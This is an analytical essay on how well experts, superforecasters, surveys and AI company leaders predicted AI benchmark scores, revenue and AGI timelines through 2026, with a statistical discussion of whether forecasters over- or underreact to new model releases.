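AI Digest's respondents were close on FrontierMath, but LEAP's panellists were much too cautious. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and most of the panel were less optimistic than he was. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had made their forecast months earlier, with less evidence, so they probably did better because they believed more strongly in fast progress.

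Todd gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between what that pace and the older one implied. He also misjudged how much progress a rise in a percentage score represents. When AI improves steadily, its score on a benchmark tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

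On that scale, the rise from 2% to 40.7% in the AI Digest table multiplies the odds by about 34, and another year of the same growth would have taken the score to about 96%. This is easier to see in hindsight, because the first year included one very large jump, when OpenAI announced o3, and nobody could be sure that progress would be as fast again.

The gap was similar on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but the best model had scored 53% by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, even the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters did not expect a score of 60% or more on the hard problems until 2030.

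LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date fastest. In its spring 2026 survey, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours. That result alone accounted for most of the increase the experts had expected by the end of the year.

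The median expert's answer implied a doubling about every seven months, METR's original estimate. A doubling every four months, the faster pace Kokotajlo had adopted in April, would have led to about 6.4 hours by December. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track. The typical panellist may not have used a trend at all, but the error is about as large as you would expect from someone still using the old trend after a faster one had replaced it.

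### The 2022 existential-risk tournament

In a longer test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

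| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progress surprised both experts and superforecasters, but it surprised superforecasters more. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate, because both had been too optimistic about green technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture. Their better score on AI may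 therefore come partly from optimism about their own subject, as well as from knowledge of it.

The typical participant was also no more accurate than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' answers was much more accurate than the typical participant's answers, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. This result supports the trend forecasters' method, but it gives little help in choosing between an old trend and a faster new one.

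Good Judgment discusses a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that they were close, and he now works with a company that builds such agents. Matching skilled forecasters falls short of overtaking them, so the 2028 forecast is still open, but it looks more likely to prove too late than too early.

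### An open mathematical problem, expected in 2054

AI researchers made one of the largest errors. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, according to its *FAQ*. The 2,778 respondents in the 2023 round gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The December 2024 round had more than 1,000 respondents, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

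OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey. AI had already disproved a less famous conjecture, the unit distance conjecture, in May 2026. It concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. One mathematician writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that if a person had submitted the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, it would have deserved acceptance "without any hesitation".

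Other forecasters did only somewhat better. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts a similar question in August and September 2025: how likely was AI to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one? The experts put the chance at 60% by 2040. Todd put it at 7% by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

The researchers' median of 2054 still left some chance of a solution by September 2026, about 3% if the typical respondent spread the first 50% of her probability evenly over the years to 2054. The LEAP experts' 60%, spread in the same way, gives about 4% for the first year. Events this unlikely do occur, so one alone would be a weak reason to distrust a group. The case against these forecasts is stronger because the forecasts for FrontierMath and the Olympiad, two other tests of mathematics, erred in the same direction.

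Progress was less surprising on tasks where nobody could check the answer automatically. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviews the milestones she had set for the year. One was solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, which she chose because every model had failed the hardest one in 2025. Several AI systems met this milestone in July with perfect scores. Another was writing an original ten-hour text adventure, as good as a classic of the genre, from a one-paragraph prompt. No model had clearly done this by August.

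### Revenue

The AI Digest survey's forecast of $16 billion was little more than half of what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning a year later. Part of the error came from the starting figure the survey gave respondents, $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from the previous August. The correct figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents typically expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold.

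Forecasters expected more revenue in 2026, but their forecasts were still too low. According to Todd, superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the combined figure at $105 billion in August, compared with $30 billion at the end of 2025. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which most readers considered aggressive, put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion by then.

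The companies seem to have underestimated themselves too. Epoch AI cites reports to investors that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic projected four times or less. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, which leaves roughly $10 billion of the combined total for Anthropic. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about 6.5 times. The comparison is rough because a budget may refer to total revenue over the year rather than annualised revenue. In 2025, Palazzolo and Efrati had likewise noted in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had quadrupled to $4 billion in about half a year and that the company should easily beat its main projection.

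A company that misses its projection may have hired too many people or disappointed its investors, so managers have reason to choose a figure they can beat. A revenue projection is therefore a different kind of statement from a prediction about what AI will be able to do, even when the same chief executive is responsible for both.

Todd thinks his own revenue forecast is the one that may prove too high. He expected all the leading AI companies to reach a combined $225 billion by the end of 2026.

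### Growth, jobs and public attention

Most forecasters expected no large effect of AI on GDP or employment by 2026, and they were right. Todd, who thought in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as usual for a while. The outcome fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory but doesn't favour it over Todd's view, because both led to the same prediction for these years. The prediction was also an easy one, since "no change" did well in the 2022 tournament too, and a forecast that nothing large will happen can be right for many years and then turn out badly wrong.

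The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers matters to those workers, but it is too small, and its cause is too uncertain, to count as a large effect on the whole labour market.

AI use at work grew a little faster than forecasters expected. Most of LEAP's panel thought AI would assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Use can rise much faster in a single profession. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though some mathematicians may have used AI earlier without acknowledging it.

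AI Digest's respondents overestimated public attention to AI by a factor of three. Some expected job losses and fears about safety to make AI a leading national worry in 2025. Hardly any Americans named technology when asked for the country's most important problem, though most tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Respondents who followed AI every day may have assumed that other people thought about it as often as they did.

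An older analysis, published by Open Philanthropy, found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI companies' revenue has since been an exception to this pattern.

### What company leaders predicted

Leaders' best-known predictions have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions about AI, and by 4 September 2026 it had settled five. One was correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It graded these four as misses:

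| Who, and when | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | AI would make radiologists obsolete | 2021 |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI would be smarter than any human | End of 2025 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents would join the workforce | 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code | 2025 |

These predictions failed to different degrees. Amodei was probably early by a year or less for his own industry, since in June 2026 he wrote that models did most of the programming at leading AI companies. Hinton's deadline passed five years ago, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Musk's prediction is also false at the end of 2026, because people are still better than AI at many tasks.

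Todd's assessment of leaders is more favorable than the one in the ledger. He finds that they were mostly only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. He also credits Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

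The two verdicts differ partly because each side chose its examples differently. The ledger collects the predictions that got the most attention, often because they were extreme. It also marks each one as a hit or a miss, so an event that comes four months late counts as a miss, just like one that comes ten years late. Todd asks how late the event was, which favours people who get the direction right. The ledger's standard may be more useful for deciding whether to hire programmers next year, while Todd's is better for judging whether leaders invent progress that never comes.

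### The grading of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors filled *AI 2027* with numbers partly so that they could check it later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65. At that rate, the rapid acceleration that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

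Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a better grade, since their mean was 75% and their median was 84%. But seven of them concerned computing power, which was growing mostly on schedule, so the group averaged within each subject first to keep one subject from dominating.

The scenario was least accurate about SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, which was about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. OpenAI reached the predicted valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group now thinks the real lead was at most two months. The group judged most of the scenario's descriptions accurate, including its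 description of AI agents that impress people in demonstrations but are too unreliable for widespread use.

Lifland and colleagues raised their grade in August 2026, and by November they thought AI was speeding up AI progress more than the scenario had predicted. In February they had considered this one of the areas where reality was furthest behind. Some of the change was real acceleration, but some came from better measurement, because they had relied mostly on staff surveys and guesses until METR's study of Anthropic.

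### What these scores can't settle

All these comparisons depend on fewer independent results than they seem to. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts thought each of the four AI results more likely than superforecasters did, but all four results share one cause, the faster than expected improvement of language models. If they count as a single observation, the experts' average probability is about 2.5 times the superforecasters', and someone who started out undecided about which group to trust on AI should be 72% confident in the experts. If the four results were independent, the probabilities would be multiplied together, making the ratio about 65 and her confidence 98%.

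Organisers also choose questions because people are arguing about them. A survey about AI in 2025 includes the newest and hardest benchmarks, where scores have the most room to rise, and leaves out abilities that nobody knows how to measure. About half of the AI Digest questions concerned skills related to automating AI research. Forecasters who expected fast progress on such skills would score well on this survey but might do worse on one about robotics or novel-writing.

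Many of the reviewers graded their own work. Todd scored his own forecasts, and the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario and helped write the review of the AI Digest survey. All three reviews report embarrassing errors, which is reassuring, but the reviewers still decided which measures to count. The investors' *State of AI Report* has graded its own forecasts for longer. Its predictions page lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025 (State of AI Report, 2026). This 48% hit rate can't be compared with the ledger's 20%, because the forecasters didn't attach probabilities and anyone can raise a hit rate by making safer predictions.

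Nobody has yet scored a forecast of AGI, and short-run accuracy has so far done little to show whose long-run forecasts are right. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the first 38 questions held about the same range of views on existential risk by 2100 as people who did badly. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

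One reason is that long-run forecasts depend on beliefs that benchmarks don't test. According to Epoch, for example, Lifland and Erdil disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores mean for AGI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) presents both sides of this dispute. It suggests that AI's success on hard mathematical problems makes it difficult to dismiss the possibility that AI will surpass people at every intellectual task, but also argues that standard tests miss judgement, imagination and bodily experience.

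A failed short-run forecast can count heavily against a long-run one that depends on it. Suppose a researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in 2054 and to reach AGI in 2060, and thought the first was a necessary step towards the second. If AI solves the problem in 2026, she loses her reason for thinking that AGI had to wait until after 2054, and she needs a new argument to keep her 2060 date. She can't just move that date forward by 28 years, though, because the problem may have needed less general ability than she supposed. An economist whose late date rests on slow adoption has much less reason to change it.

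Forecasters can also check a long-run model's inputs before the date it predicts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits Cotra's 2020 model, which used the computing power AGI might require to estimate when it would arrive. Tom Davidson's 2023 version allowed for AI that improves itself and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with what Epoch had since measured. Such a comparison can show that a model assumed too little growth in one input, even though nobody can yet say whether 2043 is too late.

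Some forecasters avoid the problem of defining AGI by predicting what people will say about it. *2025 in AI predictions* records the journalist Kevin Roose's view that at least one company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists at 1%, and domain experts put it at 9%. Both groups will be badly surprised if he does, and his not doing so would be only weak evidence about which group forecast better.

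## Whether forecasters overreact to the latest release

Judging how a forecaster reacts to news requires comparing her forecasts from before and after it. The accuracy of her final forecast isn't enough, because she could overreact to every release and still end up close by luck, or weigh each release correctly and still be far off because she started with a poor estimate.

### Forecasts before and after o3

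AI Digest's survey for 2025 was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI happened to announce o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, which lets readers compare forecasts made before the announcement with those made after it.

The announcement affected forecasts most on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this was already above the median early forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the early median about 30% below the final score of 40.7% and the later median about 10% above it. These differences must be in percentage points, because a median 30% smaller than 40.7% would be about 28%, which is higher than o3's score. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%.

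Epoch AI's reviewer calls this slight "overupdating" and admits to the same mistake. Forecasts rose by about 40 points when 30 would have been right. But the later median was much closer to the outcome than the early one, and part of the overshoot came from differences in how OpenAI and Epoch tested o3. The 24% was OpenAI's figure, while Epoch's best measurement was 18.7%, and the survey used Epoch's measurements to decide the outcome. Someone who started from OpenAI's figure and added the right amount of progress would have ended up about five points too high.

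A few Metaculus users went further. The site's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* at one point showed a forecast of 65.7% from 15 people. The latest estimate on its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* is 42.4%, from 22 people. The fall looks like a correction, but forecasts should also fall as less time remains to set a new record.

Later respondents also gave generally higher forecasts for RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research. The best score in the survey's materials had risen only from 0.60 to 0.61, so they seem to have generalized from o3's results on other tests. The overall median forecast was very close to the outcome, so there is little sign that they overreacted.

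The reaction on SWE-bench Verified is harder to judge because respondents started from different figures. The organisers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened, and some people reasoned from 55% when o3 had reportedly reached 71.7%. OpenAI's figure also counted the best of five attempts, according to Binksmith and colleagues, while the survey accepted only single attempts. Nobody had published a Cybench score for o3. The organisers listed 35% as the Cybench record because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured OpenAI's older o1 model at 45%. This omission may explain part of the group's underestimate.

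The leaderboard in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 people, of whom 138 made their forecasts before o3 and 275 after it. Because different people answered in the two periods, the survey can't show how much any one person's forecast changed. The later group may also have held different views from the start, since supporters of the survey were still recruiting in January. Jonas_ (2025), in *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*, urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to take part before it closed and to invite public intellectuals who write about AI.

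The leaderboard offers weak evidence that o3 improved people's forecasts on the whole, even though they overshot on FrontierMath. Kokotajlo came 41st overall and eighth among the early forecasters, so people who answered after o3 took 33 of the top 41 places. If timing had made no difference, they would have taken about 27.

### Why named forecasters moved together

Comparing several forecasts by the same person avoids the problem of the group of forecasters changing over time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) does this for 13 named people, including Kokotajlo, Amodei, Cotra and Erdil, as well as for Metaculus and FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools. The milestone they forecast is roughly when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

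From 2023 to early 2025, most of these forecasters, though not Tamay Besiroglu, moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd moved their dates later, and only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) described the first of these reversals at the end of January, just before the second became clear. Expectations of early AGI had spread after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. By late 2025, he said, people expected AGI even later than they had before those models came out.

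The directions of the changes are more reliable than the exact dates. A longer version of the post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), warns that the forecasters defined AGI differently and that some changed definitions between forecasts. The author also rounded every forecast to one of four dates and had to guess some of the uncertainty ranges.

The pattern troubled him because he felt he knew which way he would move next. If expected updates average to zero, he should already have made any revision he can see coming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had raised a similar problem in 2023 about people who become much more worried about AI each time a stronger model appears. Their reaction makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but less sense if they had expected a model that good and hadn't let that expectation affect them until they could use the model.

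But forecasters who see the same news will tend to move together even if each is reasoning well. Suppose eight people revise their forecasts, and each is equally likely to move earlier or later. If they respond to unrelated evidence, the chance that all eight move the same way is 1 in 128. If they all respond to the same two or three AI models, agreement is hardly surprising, and we learn little more from eight revisions than from one. They can all move the same way without any of them having known the direction in advance.

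Forecasters also learn from each other. Lifland and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* prefers to publish probabilities that lean towards their own view, to avoid "deference cascades", in which people copy opinions that were already partly copied.

A median date can also move later without any news. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each coming year, which puts her median about 6.6 years away. If a year passes without AGI and she still thinks the annual chance is 10%, her median is still 6.6 years away, so the date has moved a year later. She could have predicted this revision, but it isn't a mistake, because her original forecast included a 10% chance that AGI would arrive that year. Most people in the tracker probably gave AGI little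 chance of arriving in 2025, so this effect is unlikely to explain much of that year's shift, and it can't explain why dates moved earlier in 2026.

The tracker shows only the forecasts people made. A fairer test of the author's worry would ask forecasters in January what they expect to forecast in April. If most of them correctly predicted the direction of the change, the worry would be justified.

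### A test of too much movement

Economists have a way to test for overreaction that doesn't require anyone to know the right forecast. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be learning something. They measure two quantities for a probability p:

movement = sum of (new p − old p)²

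uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when the forecaster is sure of the answer. If a forecaster starts with the right prior and follows Bayes' theorem, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives and however often.

For a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2 × old p − 1) × (old p − new p). A rational forecaster expects her new probability to equal her old one on average, so the second factor, and therefore the whole expression, averages zero. The expression is positive when a forecast moves back towards 50%, so the test measures how often people become confident and then less confident.

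Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, which gives movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, which gives movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

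Now suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, each after a new release:

| Forecast | Change | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | – | – | 0.2100 |
| 0.55 | +0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 |
| 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.2275 |
| 0.60 | +0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.2400 |

The forecaster has changed her mind three times. Her movement adds up to 0.165, but her uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.24. A rational forecaster who starts at 0.30 should expect total movement of 0.21 by the time the answer is known. This forecaster still has 0.24 to come on average, which would bring her total to about 0.4.

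That suggests excess movement, but one such path doesn't prove it, because a rational forecaster can meet a run of contradictory news. Augenblick and Rabin show how extreme a single path must be before anyone can rule out bad luck. Under their simplest bound, a rational forecaster who starts at a probability of 0.30 has total movement above 4.2 no more than 5% of the time. A tighter bound lowers that limit to about 2.5. The forecaster in the table would need about 45 swings like hers to reach even 2.5.

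Too little movement is even harder to detect in a single path. A politician who will lose if he makes a single gaffe may start with a 50% chance of winning. If he never makes one, his chance rises to 100% in tiny daily steps, so total movement is almost zero even though the forecaster made no mistake.

The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement in their forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very brief fluctuations. This gives some reason to trust changes in a busy market's prices more than changes in an individual's forecasts.

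Forecasts may show excess movement because a person reads too much into each piece of news, or because she forgets what she already knew and treats the news as if it were all the evidence. Large enough random errors in the recorded forecasts can also look like excess movement. Revising a forecast without any news adds movement too. One reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update compared their dates with the group's, then revised their own after a second look, conceding that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

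Frequent revisions alone are not a sign of overreaction. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* calculates that a probability that starts at 50% and moves one point at a time will take about 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. Movement is measured as the sum of squared changes, so each step adds 0.0001 to an expected total of 0.25. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that would mean four or five revisions a week. If each revision were ten points instead, the expected number would be only about 25.

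### What the test can and can't use

This test doesn't work on the tracker's data, because the tracker records median dates. The rule applies to probabilities, and a version for means says that expected movement equals the expected fall in variance, but the rule doesn't apply to medians. Researchers can't simply switch to mean dates because, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out, the mean is undefined for anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive.

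One way to check for overreaction is to track the probability of reaching AGI by a fixed date. On Metaculus, the implied chance of general AI by April 2030 was 50% in early 2025, about 33% in late October 2025 and 50% again in November 2026. The two changes of 17 points give movement (the sum of the squared changes) of about 0.058. That is almost a quarter of the total movement the crowd should expect before the answer is known, yet its uncertainty was the same at the end as at the start.

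This points slightly towards overreaction. But it covers one forecast at only three dates, and new users joined in between. If the forecast also swung between those dates, the real movement was larger. A proper test would need hundreds of probabilities for different AI questions, with every revision recorded.

### The case that forecasts move too little

A person who underreacts to news will keep being surprised in the same way and keep revising her forecast in the same direction. Suppose her probability rises from 50% to 90% in four ten-point steps. Her movement is only 0.04, while her uncertainty falls by 0.16. One path like this is no stronger evidence than the path in the table, but a group that keeps moving this way has probably been updating too slowly.

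The scored forecasts contain many surprises of this kind, on both benchmarks and revenue. AI Digest's respondents greatly underestimated revenue, even though Epoch AI thinks they were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone else.

Revenue is better evidence than the benchmark scores, which may reflect a single unexpected advance. Forecasters underestimated revenue in 2025, and did so again in 2026 after seeing the 2025 result. But two years is a short record, and growth that fast could have stopped at any time.

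Both criticisms can be right if people misjudge how informative different kinds of news are. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) used a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

An invented example shows how this could work for AI. A forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance. The correct likelihood ratio for a company's demonstration is 1.2, but she uses 1.5, so she moves to 39% instead of 34%. Later, when her forecast is again 30%, she sees a careful set of measurements. The correct ratio is 10, but she uses 4, so she moves to 63% instead of 81%. Her forecast would move too much after every demonstration and still lag behind the trend.

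This would explain why people's AGI dates swing from one season to the next while their revenue forecasts stay too low. The o3 results fit less well, because people overshot even though a jump from 2% to 24% was strong evidence about FrontierMath. Augenblick and colleagues didn't study AI forecasts, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The case for underreaction is stronger than the case for overreaction for quantities that people can measure within a year or two, such as revenue, because the outcomes are known. The reversals in AGI dates look like overreaction, but shared news could also have produced them.

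### Signs of a sound revision

Readers can often judge a revision before anyone knows the outcome. This is easier if the forecaster wrote down the old forecast before the news, since people easily misremember having expected what happened. The AI Futures Project recorded forecasts for 2025 and found it useful enough to do so again for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion.

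It helps more if the forecaster also said beforehand what result would change her mind, and by how much. Suppose she gives a milestone a 30% chance and the next model a 40% chance of passing a stated threshold. She plans to raise her forecast for the milestone to 45% if the model passes and lower it to 20% if it fails. Her plan is consistent, because 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 20 = 30. If she had planned to stay at 30% after a failure, she would have been counting only good news as evidence, and she could have seen the mistake before the model came out.

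Forecasters should also separate what they learned about AI from what they changed in their method. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project listed its reasons for earlier dates, beginning with the switch to METR's new version of time horizons. The update's subtitle, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", shows a healthy attitude, but the list is more useful for working out how much of the change came from new models.

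In August the group also separated the model's output from each author's own judgement. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The authors mostly chose their inputs without looking at the resulting dates, though they disclosed that Lifland had seen the results of the simpler uplift model before setting his. They also conceded that they might have favoured their existing views without noticing. Kokotajlo had recorded that he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, so readers who see all three change their forecasts can avoid treating the changes as independent.
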